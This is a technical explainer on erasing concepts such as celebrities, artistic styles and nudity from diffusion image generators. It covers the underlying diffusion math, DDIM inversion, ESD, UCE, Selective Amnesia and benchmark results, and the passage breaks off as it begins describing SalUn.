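# Erasing concepts from diffusion models by training on images instead of prompts

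## How diffusion models draw a concept and how erasure usually works

Concept erasure means changing the weights of a trained image generator so that it no longer draws a chosen concept, such as an object, an artist's style, a particular person or nudity. The practice developed around Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose weights anyone can download. A safety filter added to such a model offers little protection, because anyone with the code can switch it off. Retraining on cleaned data takes far more computation than editing the weights, and the model can still draw the unwanted content. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers had filtered explicit images out of the training data, took 150,000 GPU-hours to train. It still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, as detected by NudeNet,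 from 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for the older version 1.4.

Most erasure methods work on the concept's name. After an engineer erases "church" this way, the prompt "a church" may no longer produce one. Another test is to take a photograph of a church, work out the noise-like starting point from which the model would have drawn it, and start the erased model there. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on a range of erasure methods and report that the erased concept still appears. The result is hard to interpret. They distinguish forgetting an image (the model can no longer generate that one picture with reasonable likelihood) from forgetting a concept (it can no longer generate any picture of the kind). People who want churches erased want the concept forgotten, but a test that starts from one photograph bears most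 directly on the image.

A smaller group of methods trains on pictures of the concept instead of its name. These methods may remove the church itself from the model rather than only disconnect the word from it, or the church may survive them too. Starting the model from a church photograph might not show which is true, because the photograph may already supply most of what makes the output look like a church. Choosing among these possibilities requires knowing a little about how the model works, mainly the different places where words and pictures enter it.

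### From noise to picture

A diffusion model learns to draw by learning to remove noise from pictures. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) trains a network, the *denoiser*, to predict the random Gaussian noise that has been mixed into a picture. To draw something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the denoiser to estimate what to remove at each step.

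Ho and colleagues did this on pixels. Stable Diffusion does it on a *latent*, a compressed form of the picture. This idea comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) and greatly reduced the compute needed for training and sampling. An encoder turns the picture into the latent, the denoiser works there, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the latent for a 512 × 512 pixel picture is a 4 × 64 × 64 block of about 16,000 numbers.

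Write $z_0$ for the clean latent and $\epsilon$ for a block of Gaussian noise of the same size. The noisy latent at level $t$ is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first level to nearly 0 at the last. One formula gives any level directly, so training needn't add the noise step by step. "Nearly 0" is meant literally. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, which has a thousand levels, the picture's own contribution at the last level is about 0.6 percent of its original strength.

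Training then draws a random picture, a random level and a random block of noise, and adjusts the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ to shrink the squared error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big\|^2 ,$$

with $c$ standing for the text that goes with the picture.

Predicting the noise may sound like an odd way to learn about churches. But anyone who knows $z_t$ and the noise in it can solve the mixing formula for the clean latent:

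$$\hat z_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\Big[\,z_t - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\Big] .$$

So every noise prediction is also a guess at the finished picture, and the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the two as mathematically equivalent. The basis for the guess changes with the noise level. Near the end of drawing, $z_t$ is almost the finished picture, so a denoiser can do well by only cleaning up what it receives. Near the beginning, there is hardly any picture to clean, so the guess has to come from the prompt and from what the weights hold about pictures in general. If erasure has removed a concept from the weights, the effect should therefore show mainly at high noise levels.

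### How the words get in

Text reaches the denoiser through *cross-attention* layers. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. Inside each cross-attention layer, two matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ turn each text vector into a key and a value, while the half-finished picture supplies a query for each location. Where a query matches the key for "church", the layer adds that word's value to that part of the picture. *Self-attention* layers relate parts of the picture to one another and take no text.

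Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues used two similar pictures of a car, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt, to show how cross-attention and self-attention differ. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car's features when the word was in the prompt, while the self-attention layers contributed in both cases. Their project page describes cross-attention as a gateway for the text and self-attention as responding to how a thing looks. This difference is the main reason to suspect that the model stores a concept in two places, one tied to its name and one not.

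Stable Diffusion also leans on the prompt harder than plain training would make it, by a technique called classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without the condition, by randomly discarding the condition for some of the training examples. At drawing time the network runs twice on the same noisy latent. One run has the prompt $c$. The other has the *null prompt* $\varnothing$, which *DiG-IN* (2023) spells out as the encoding of an empty string. The sampler combines them:

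$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

The prompt has no effect when $s=0$, and $s=1$ gives the ordinary prompted prediction. In practice $s$ is larger than 1, which exaggerates the prompt's effect. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues used 7.5 when they measured image quality.

The difference in brackets is the model's estimate of what the word adds. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues amplified this difference tenfold and decoded it, the patterns and attributes of the named concept were visible. Ho and Salimans compare it to the gradient of an implicit classifier that scores how well a picture fits its prompt, but they warn that with real networks it need not be the gradient of any classifier.

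The null-prompt run gets less attention than the prompted run, but it matters more here. It reflects which pictures the model treats as likely without a prompt. *Unconditional Priors Matter!* (2025) describes the prompted run as modeling the distribution of pictures given the prompt, and the null-prompt run as modeling that of pictures in general. Training drops captions at random, so the denoiser will also have learned from some church photographs without captions. The *image prior* is the range of pictures the denoiser treats as likely when the text does not name the concept. The null prompt is the simplest case, but the definition also covers prompts such as "a village on a hill", which may well produce a picture with a steeple.

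### Running the generator backwards

In the original recipe the sampler adds a bit of fresh noise at every step, so one starting point can lead to many pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also supports sampling with no fresh noise. Their method, DDIM for short, uses the guess $\hat z_0$ from above and steps to a slightly cleaner latent:

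$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c).$$

Each step estimates the finished picture, then adds the predicted noise back at a slightly lower level than before. Nothing is random after the start, so for a given prompt the picture depends only on the *seed latent*, the noise-like latent from which generation starts. Song and colleagues also found that runs of 20 and 1,000 steps from the same seed latent produce pictures that share most high-level features but differ in details.

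A deterministic path can be walked the other way, and this is *DDIM inversion*. It begins with a finished picture, encodes it, and steps toward noise:

$$z_{t+1} \approx \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c).$$

The formula is approximate because an exact reversal would need the denoiser's prediction at $z_{t+1}$, and $z_{t+1}$ is what the step is meant to compute. Inversion instead uses the prediction at $z_t$ and relies on the two predictions being close. More steps make them closer. Song and colleagues inverted and regenerated each test picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 500. The typical pixel error therefore fell from about 12 percent of the range with 10 steps to about 1 percent with 500.

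However, inversion can reproduce a picture without recovering the seed latent that generated it. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) tested how well known seed latents could be recovered from generated pictures of faces, bedrooms and churches. The approximation was worst in the first inversion steps, where the picture is still almost clean, and it stayed bad there even with 1,000 steps. Some refinements, which repeat each step until it is self-consistent, reconstructed the pictures well. But when the researchers mixed the recovered latent with the true one and generated from the mixture, the results were poor, which suggests that the recovered latent was not the sort of noise the model normally starts from. The models worked on pixels and took no text, so the numbers may not carry over to Stable Diffusion, but the distinction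 between recovering a picture and recovering its seed latent does.

People also use inversion to edit photographs. If someone wants to see a photographed street in snow, typing "a street in snow" gives a different street. Inverting the photograph and regenerating it with a changed prompt has a fair chance of keeping the layout, because the seed latent and the prompt are separate inputs and only the prompt has changed. Several well-known editing methods, including Prompt-to-Prompt, rely on this. So when an erased model receives an inverted church photograph, the user may be editing a photo rather than attacking the model.

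### Three ways to hand the model a picture

Inversion is one way to give the model a picture, and recovery tests use two others. They differ in how much of the church is present before denoising starts.

An *inverted latent* replaces the random seed latent. It looks like noise and is nominally at the noisiest level, but a deterministic process produced it. It contains the information needed to redraw the photograph approximately, encoded by the denoiser's own predictions. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) remark in *M-ErasureBench*, a benchmark of erasure under different kinds of input, that such a latent inherently preserves information about the concept.

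To start from a *partly noised image*, an approach that the editing method SDEdit made familiar, the user picks an intermediate level $t$, applies the mixing formula with fresh random noise, and lets the model finish from there. The noise destroys part of the picture, which Weng and colleagues give as the reason people moved on to inversion for editing. This loss is useful for testing because the tester decides how much to destroy. With light noise, the church is still visible and the model only sharpens it. With heavy noise, perhaps only a pale vertical shape remains against the sky, and the model turns it into a steeple if it can still draw one, or into something else, such as a poplar, if it can't.

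An *image prompt* is a reference picture given to the model as a condition, alongside the text or in place of it. An image encoder turns the picture into a set of features, which enter the model through cross-attention. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) notes in its overview of the architecture that cross-attention can carry image features as well as words. Generation still starts from random noise, not from the picture's layout or pixels, so if a church appears in the output, the denoiser has composed it, guided by the image features.

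### Erasing by name

*Text-keyed erasure* is erasure whose training signal is the concept's name. The method that set the pattern in 2023 is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, from the paper by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues. They wanted a new model that gives each picture $x$ the probability

$$P_\theta(x) \;\propto\; \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}} ,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the original model and $\eta$ sets the strength. The more a picture looks like a $c$, the more its probability drops. Turned into noise predictions, and written out as a squared error in the way *FlowErase-RL* (2026) has it, the training loss is

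$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]\Big)\Big\|^2 .$$

The target in the large parentheses is the guidance formula with the scale set to $-\eta$. Guidance pushes a picture toward the word, so with a negative scale ESD trains the network to push away from it. In each training step, the model being edited produces a half-finished picture from the prompt "church". A frozen copy of the original model runs on that picture twice, once with the word and once without, to compute the target, and the edited model is then adjusted slightly toward it. A thousand steps were enough, and the training required no collected photographs.

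The loss doesn't quite match the aim, though, because the aim concerns $P_\theta(x)$, the probability of a picture whatever the prompt, while the loss constrains only the prediction under $c$. It has no term for what the edited model predicts under the null prompt or under "a village on a hill", so any change in those predictions is a side effect of changing weights they share with the prediction under $c$.

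The size of the side effect depends on which weights are trained. The variant ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and its effect is mostly limited to prompts that name the concept, so erasing "Van Gogh" leaves other painters' styles nearly unchanged. ESD-u trains everything except those layers, and its effect spreads further. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues therefore used ESD-u for nudity, which appears in images even when the prompt never mentions it. On the same 4,703 prompts, many without explicit terms, the number of images in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134 after erasure. This is decent evidence that erasing a concept by name can also affect prompts that don't contain the name, though the evidence still comes from typed prompts.

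Results for objects were more mixed. The researchers erased ten classes, one per model, and had a standard classifier (a ResNet-50) label the output for "an image of a [class name]". Averaged over the classes, its accuracy dropped from 78.2 to 12.6 percent on the erased class and from 78.2 to 63.2 percent on the other nine. Accuracy fell least for church, from 73.8 to 54.2 percent, and in some of the pictures ESD had removed the crosses but left the building. Strengthening the erasure by raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity erased from 83 to 92 percent, but it also increased the loss of classifier accuracy on unrelated objects from 7 to 34 percent.

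The other standard method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), needs no training loop. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) solve a least-squares problem for new matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$. With these matrices, the text vector for an erased name produces the keys and values of something else (an artist's name becomes "art", "nudity" becomes the empty prompt), while a list of protected names keeps its original keys and values. All other weights in the denoiser stay unchanged.

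Researchers usually score all these methods by *recovery rate*, the share of test outputs in which a classifier or detector finds the erased concept. The rate means little unless the reader knows which detector the tester used and what input the model received. Weng and colleagues used GroundingDINO and plain prompts naming ten everyday classes, and measured rates of 96.1 percent for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, 26.5 percent after ESD and 18.5 percent after UCE.

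ESD and UCE are old methods by now, but *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) still uses both as baselines, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues continue the work on one-shot edits in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026). The image generators have changed more than the baselines. Newer ones such as Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (a direction of travel between noise and picture) instead of the noise itself. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) points out that ESD in its original form doesn't fit Stable Diffusion 3, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the loss rewritten for velocities. Rusanovsky and colleagues tested only erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their findings about inverted latents apply primarily to a 2022 model.

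### Erasing with pictures

*Image-trained erasure* uses a set of pictures, generated or real, as its training signal. Its vocabulary comes from machine unlearning, the older practice of making a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. *Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) splits the data into a *forget set*, pictures of the concept to be erased, and a *retain set*, pictures the model must still be able to generate. The model can generate both sets itself before erasure starts, so neither has to come from the original training data, which outsiders seldom have. Selective Amnesia also needs *surrogate images*, which the model learns to produce in place of the concept. Three later methods, SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands, also make a model unlearn a set of pictures, each with its own objective.

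The two families overlap. ESD also uses pictures in training, the half-finished ones that the model draws itself, but only as points at which to compare predictions. The correction comes entirely from the difference the name makes to those predictions. Image-trained methods, in turn, may still use the name. Heng and Soh's forget set pairs each picture with its label, and their training changes what the model draws when it receives that label. A method can therefore train on a thousand church pictures and still mostly change how the model responds to the word "church".

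## Selective Amnesia: retraining the concept's name on substitute images

Selective Amnesia adapts its tools from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn new tasks without losing old ones. Heng and Soh instead started with a network that could already draw two things, and wanted it to forget one and keep the other. They also wanted a method that doesn't depend on how one particular generator works. ESD, for example, needs the guidance formula, while Selective Amnesia also applies to variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator that decodes a picture from a short random code in one pass.

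### From Bayes' rule to a training objective

Write $D_f$ for the forget set, $D_r$ for the retain set and $\theta$ for the model's weights. The existing model learned from both sets. The ideal replacement would be a model that learned only from $D_r$, and the derivation looks for weights that are probable given $D_r$ alone. Bayes' rule connects the two cases:

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_f,D_r)=\log p(D_f\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_r)+C .$$

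Here $p(D_f\mid\theta)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the forget set, and $C$ collects everything that doesn't depend on $\theta$. Rearranging gives the quantity of interest:

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_r)=-\log p(D_f\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_f,D_r)+C .$$

Good weights, then, make the forget set improbable while remaining plausible as weights for the full data. Nobody can compute the second term exactly for a large network, so Heng and Soh approximate it with *elastic weight consolidation*, a standard technique from continual learning. The original weights $\theta^*$ sit at the peak of that term, and near a peak a smooth function looks like an upside-down bowl. The approximation replaces the term with such a bowl:

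$$\log p(\theta\mid D_f,D_r)\approx-\lambda\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 + C.$$

The loss penalizes each weight $\theta_i$ for moving away from its original value $\theta_i^*$, and $F_i$ sets how steep the penalty is. $F_i$, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, is the average squared slope of the model's log-likelihood with respect to that weight. If a small change to a weight changes the output a lot, its $F_i$ is large and the penalty keeps it close to its original value, while weights that barely affect the output can move freely. The number $\lambda$ scales the whole penalty.

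So far the objective contains no pictures from the retain set. In preliminary experiments, Heng and Soh found that the model gradually lost its ability to draw the things it was supposed to keep. They therefore added *generative replay*, in which the original model generates pictures of the retained concepts before erasure starts and the new model keeps training on them. To get this from the same derivation, they add $\log p(D_r\mid\theta)$ to both sides and apply Bayes' rule again on the left, which gives

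$$\log p(\theta\mid D_r)=\tfrac12\Big[-\log p(D_f\mid\theta)-\lambda\sum_i\tfrac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2+\log p(D_r\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)\Big]+C .$$

Selective Amnesia treats the prior $p(\theta)$ as uniform, so the prior drops out. If every term were exact, the replay term would change nothing, because the right-hand side would average two correct expressions for the same quantity. The replay term helps because the quadratic penalty only roughly approximates what the model has learned, and the replayed samples make up for some of what the penalty misses.

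The first term is still a problem, because lowering $\log p(D_f\mid\theta)$ requires computing it, and we can't do that for variational autoencoders or diffusion models. We can instead compute the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO, which never exceeds the log-likelihood. For a diffusion model, the ELBO is essentially the negative of the usual squared error in predicting noise, summed over noise levels.

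Raising the ELBO is a sound way to raise the log-likelihood, because the ELBO is a lower bound on it. But lowering the ELBO may not lower the log-likelihood, which equals the ELBO plus a gap, because training can lower the ELBO by widening the gap. Heng and Soh tried lowering the ELBO on a variational autoencoder that draws handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with zero as the digit to forget. The model continued to draw zeros, and its other digits got much worse even with replay.

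### Training on something else instead

To avoid having to lower the concept's likelihood, Selective Amnesia raises the likelihood of other images under the same name. It trains the model to produce samples from a chosen *surrogate distribution* $q(x\mid c_f)$ when given $c_f$, where $c_f$ is the name to forget and $x$ is an image. These samples are the surrogate images. This training only raises an ELBO, which is safe.

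Theorem 1 in their paper justifies the swap. Let $p(x\mid c)$ be the true distribution of pictures for the label $c$, and $p_f(c)$ the distribution over labels to forget (if there is only one such label, it has probability 1). Let $\theta^q$ be the weights that best fit the surrogate images. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x\mid c)\,p_f(c)}\big[\log p(x\mid\theta^q,c)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{p(x\mid c)\,p_f(c)}\big[\log p(x\mid\theta^*,c)\big].$$

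Both sides of the inequality are averages over real pictures of the concept. It means that a model that has learned the substitutes gives those pictures, on average, no higher log-likelihood under their label than the original model did.

This is less impressive than it looks. The theorem assumes that the original model had learned the true distribution perfectly. If so, $\theta^*$ already gives the concept's pictures the highest average log-likelihood any model could, and every other set of weights must do equally well or worse. Corollary 1 is more useful because it gives the size of the drop. If the new model also fits $q$ perfectly, then

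$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x\mid c)\,p_f(c)}\big[\log p(x\mid\theta^q,c)-\log p(x\mid\theta^*,c)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{p_f(c)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x\mid c)\,\|\,q(x\mid c)\big)\big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log p - \log q$ over samples from $p$. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same distribution and grows as they become more different.

Suppose someone erases "church" using pictures of villages, and one village picture in ten is an ordinary church picture. The divergence is then $\log 10$, so a typical church picture becomes ten times less probable under the prompt "church", but still possible. To get a bigger drop, the substitutes must look less like churches. Heng and Soh suggest uniform random pixels as an extreme choice, since natural pictures are highly structured and random pixels have no structure. By the corollary, noise is therefore a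 better substitute than a more pleasing picture, though users generally don't want a prompt to produce noise.

The guarantee also applies only to $\theta^q$, the best fit to the surrogate images alone. Real training adds the penalty and the replay term, which both pull the weights back toward the original. In addition, the guarantee covers only the probability of a picture given the label $c_f$, not what happens to the image prior.

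For a diffusion model, the finished objective comes down to minimizing

$$L_{\text{SA}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_f)\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_r)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy version of whichever picture $x$ the term has drawn, $p_r$ stands for the replayed pictures and $c_r$ for their labels. The first and last terms are the ordinary training loss for a diffusion model. The only unusual thing is that the first one has the wrong pictures for its label.

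The training objective therefore no longer uses the forget set, which the derivation started from. To forget Brad Pitt, Heng and Soh trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a thousand pictures it had generated for "a middle aged man", all labeled "Brad Pitt". No term in the objective trains the denoiser to treat a noisy picture of Brad Pitt differently. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), an early outside test, likewise says that the tuned model should produce pictures from the surrogate distribution when given the concept's name. So the pictures directly teach the model a new meaning for the name. But all prompts use the same weights, so the effect may spread beyond that name, and only experiments can show how far.

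### Airplanes and noise

The small-scale tests used diffusion models trained on ten-class image datasets, with random pixels as the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, Heng and Soh erased the airplane class and used a ResNet-34 to classify 500 images generated under the airplane label. The average probability it assigned to "airplane" fell from 0.979 to 0.156 at $\lambda=10$, close to the 0.1 expected from uniform guessing across the ten classes.

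They measured the quality of the other nine classes by FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower is better. FID improved slightly, from 9.67 to 9.08, though the pictures also became a little less varied. Without replay, FID rose to 126 and the airplane probability was still 0.737, so replay clearly contributed a lot to both preserving the other classes and erasing airplanes. On STL-10, a similar set with larger pictures, the airplane probability fell from 0.987 to 0.019, while FID worsened from 14.5 to 18.0.

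Unexpectedly, the airplane probability was 0.700 with the penalty reduced to $\lambda=1$, even though the weights had more freedom to move. Heng and Soh remark that the sample pictures at $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=10$ are hard to tell apart by eye. The classifier may be at fault, since it was trained on photographs and not on static.

A later rerun supports this suspicion. In *Unleashing Uncertainty*, Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025) used Selective Amnesia to erase each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For nine classes, their ResNet-34 classifier failed to recognize the erased class in at least 98.6 percent of the outputs. For birds, it failed in only 1.8 percent, because it classified the noise as birds even though the erasure had worked. A recovery rate measured on noise can therefore be badly wrong in either direction.

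The same rerun was less favorable on side effects, with a mean FID of 17.71 on the remaining classes. Training took 174 minutes, and computing the Fisher matrix took another 1,227. SAFEMax, the rival method that Spartalis and colleagues propose, also turns the class into noise and took about six minutes.

### Film stars

In Stable Diffusion, the surrogate can be a picture someone might want. Heng and Soh mapped Brad Pitt to "a middle aged man" and Angelina Jolie to "a middle aged woman", and in a second run mapped both to clowns. The 5,000 pictures for replay and for the Fisher matrix were generated from random prompts written by GPT-3.5. To test the results, they generated 1,000 pictures per person, 20 for each of 50 prompts containing the name, and scored them with the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which detects a face and then estimates whose it is.

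| Model | Pitt: mean detector score | Pitt: pictures without a face | Jolie: mean detector score | Jolie: pictures without a face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.606 | 10.4% | 0.738 | 11.7% |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.075 | 5.8% | 0.077 | 4.4% |
| ESD-x | 0.020 | 34.7% | 0.034 | 32.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.005 | 14.1% | 0.033 | 11.9% |

(Safe Latent Diffusion steers generation away from a concept while the model draws and leaves the weights alone.)

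Selective Amnesia has the worst detector score of the three erasure methods, but it nearly always draws a person, while about a third of the pictures from ESD-x contain no face. Most of Selective Amnesia's faces scored close to zero, and a few very high scores raised the average. Heng and Soh looked at the five highest-scoring pictures for Brad Pitt and judged that only one might pass for him. They were judging their own method, and they list human assessment as future work.

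A smaller observation is more relevant to the question of depth. Jolie played the title role in the film *Maleficent*, and the original model draws her face when asked for that character. After erasure with all layers trained, it drew someone else even though the prompt didn't contain her name, so the change had spread beyond the words used in training. It spread less when Heng and Soh trained only the cross-attention layers. The evidence is a handful of sample pictures, and the prompt still named a character whose text vector may be close to Jolie's. Still, it suggests that the choice of layers to train matters for Selective Amnesia much as it does for ESD.

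Erasing Jolie also slightly changed the model's images of Jennifer Aniston, while those of Oprah Winfrey and Jackie Chan hardly changed. Heng and Soh call this "concept leakage" and suspect that the model associates Aniston with Jolie because they look more alike. Training only the cross-attention layers eliminated the leakage but also most of the generalization. They recommend training all layers if the user can accept some changes to images of similar people.

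### Nudity

To erase nudity, Heng and Soh trained only the layers outside cross-attention, as ESD-u does. They used pictures of clothed people as substitutes for four words, including "nudity" and "naked". On the 4,703 test prompts that Gandikota and colleagues also used, NudeNet's detections of exposed body parts fell from 809 to 292, compared with 133 for ESD-u and 204 for Safe Latent Diffusion. Some detections were mistaken. Heng and Soh checked the 16 for their model in one category by hand and found that six were wrong.

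They also generated 1,000 pictures from a single prompt that names nudity. Detections fell from 3,845 to 768, or by 80 percent, compared with 64 percent on the broader prompts. The broader prompts that still produced nudity mostly named artistic styles or figures associated with it. Part of the gap probably comes from the prompts themselves, because ESD-u also reduced detections more on the explicit prompt (93 percent against 84). The rest may be because Selective Amnesia mainly changed how the model responds to certain words.

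Heng and Soh conclude more modestly that their method removes "local" concepts, such as one person, better than "global" ones like nudity. They also concede that the Fisher matrix takes a lot of computation for diffusion models, because each sample requires a sum over all noise levels, and that users have to choose the surrogate by hand. Later researchers have continued to choose surrogates by hand. *Score Forgetting Distillation* (2024) uses the same "middle aged man" and "middle aged woman" for the same two actors.

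### What later benchmarks found

The most thorough retest is *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. Moon, Lee and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with about 10,000 prompts for each of 33 concepts. They chose surrogates such as "painting" for artists' styles and "animated character" for cartoon figures.

For ten celebrities, Selective Amnesia cut the share of pictures in which the GIPHY detector found the person from 62.8 percent to 0.2 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for ESD. ESD did better in the 2023 table, but the two studies score the detector's output differently. When a single model was trained to forget nudity, violence and disturbing imagery together, the share of images that the Q16 classifier judged unsafe fell from 64.7 to 32.7 percent, about level with ESD's 34.3. Selective Amnesia did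 clearly worse than ESD on styles (19.9 against 9.8 percent) and cartoon characters (16.3 against 4.7 percent), with a vision-language model as the detector.

But Selective Amnesia also made the model much worse at other prompts. Averaged over the four categories, FID on ordinary captions rose from 13.2 to 32.6, while no other method went above 16.6. Moon and colleagues also tested 100 words close in meaning to each erased concept and counted how often the picture showed what the word named. The rate was 59 percent for the original model, 26 percent after ESD and 13 percent after Selective Amnesia. After Selective Amnesia erased Pikachu, the model drew a recognizable banana in two attempts out of ten, down from eight. After it erased Taylor Swift, the model could no longer draw a rapper or a prince.

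A model that fails at rappers and princes will also fail at Taylor Swift, so the near-zero recovery rate in the celebrity test doesn't show whether the removal was precise or the model was damaged more generally. The "slight changes" to Jennifer Aniston also look mild compared with these numbers. Heng and Soh had shown the effects on other people only through sample pictures, which left a gap in the original evidence. The benchmark used only text inputs, including translated and adversarial prompts, so it didn't test whether the model could still work from a picture of the concept.

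Selective Amnesia came last in the overall ranking. It was by far the slowest method, taking more than 476 GPU-hours to erase one concept, while ESD took under two hours and UCE a few seconds. Heng and Soh's own runs took about 20 hours on four GPUs, and they thought six hours on two GPUs could give nearly as good results.

The computation it requires may help explain why newer comparisons leave Selective Amnesia out. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, benchmarked 13 approaches to unsafe content, including SalUn but not Selective Amnesia. It is also not among the twelve techniques that Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, collected in a shared software library. Papers that propose new methods do still use it as a baseline. Ma, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PECKER*,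 report that it completely forgot the airplane class on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Their celebrity scores for it are identical to the 2023 figures, so they probably come from the original paper.

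## SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands: unlearning a set of images

SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands train on the forget set, which Selective Amnesia never does. In all three, the denoiser receives noisy images of the concept and learns to predict something other than the noise in them. The methods also train on a retain set to preserve the denoiser's other abilities.

Let $L(\theta;D)$ be the ordinary training loss on a set of images $D$ with their own captions. As before, $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set, $\theta^*$ is the original weights, and $c_f$ is the name of the concept.

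### Gradient ascent

Normal training lowers $L$, so the obvious way to unlearn some pictures is to raise $L$ on them:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D_f),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is gradient ascent, and it needs no surrogate images or retain set.

Squared error can grow without limit, so training to increase it has no natural stopping point, while ordinary training settles once the predictions are about right. The objective also doesn't specify what the denoiser should predict instead, or protect anything else that depends on the same weights. A denoiser uses much of the same knowledge (of walls, sky and perspective) to restore a church as it does to restore other pictures.

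*Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Le and colleagues, 2024), which introduced EraseDiff, tested gradient ascent on a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, with airplanes as the class to forget. Gradient ascent badly degraded the other classes, raising their FID from 9.63 to 76.73, without erasing airplanes. A classifier still gave the airplane class an average probability of 0.61, down from 0.97.

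*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) also started with gradient ascent, applied to Stable Diffusion with a penalty to keep the weights near their original values. Results got worse for concepts closely related to the target. The paper therefore switched to retraining the model to associate the target's name with other images, for example by pairing the caption "photo of Grumpy Cat" with pictures of ordinary cats, much as Selective Amnesia does.

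Stopping very early makes gradient ascent more usable. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, ran it on 500 generated pictures per concept, with their prompts. They used only 60 steps, or 10 for two of the concepts, because longer runs are known to damage the model. A ResNet-50 classifier then recognized the erased concept in 0.6 percent of the pictures generated from prompts that named it. Gradient ascent can therefore suppress a concept, but the damage has to be limited, and the three methods below do this in different ways.

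### SalUn: a fixed target and a mask over the weights

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, built on work with image classifiers, the subject of most earlier research on machine unlearning. Researchers in that field compare every method with a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Such retraining was feasible for a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, and the retrained model generated unrelated images for the label "airplane" and good images of the other classes. The unlearning methods borrowed from classifiers did much worse. Gradient ascent and training on random labels damaged the images of other classes, while after fine-tuning on the retain set alone the model still generated airplanes.

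Their diagnosis was that these methods change too many weights, or the wrong ones. SalUn (short for "saliency unlearning") therefore begins by choosing which weights may change. It computes the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set, once, at the original weights, and builds a mask with one entry per weight:

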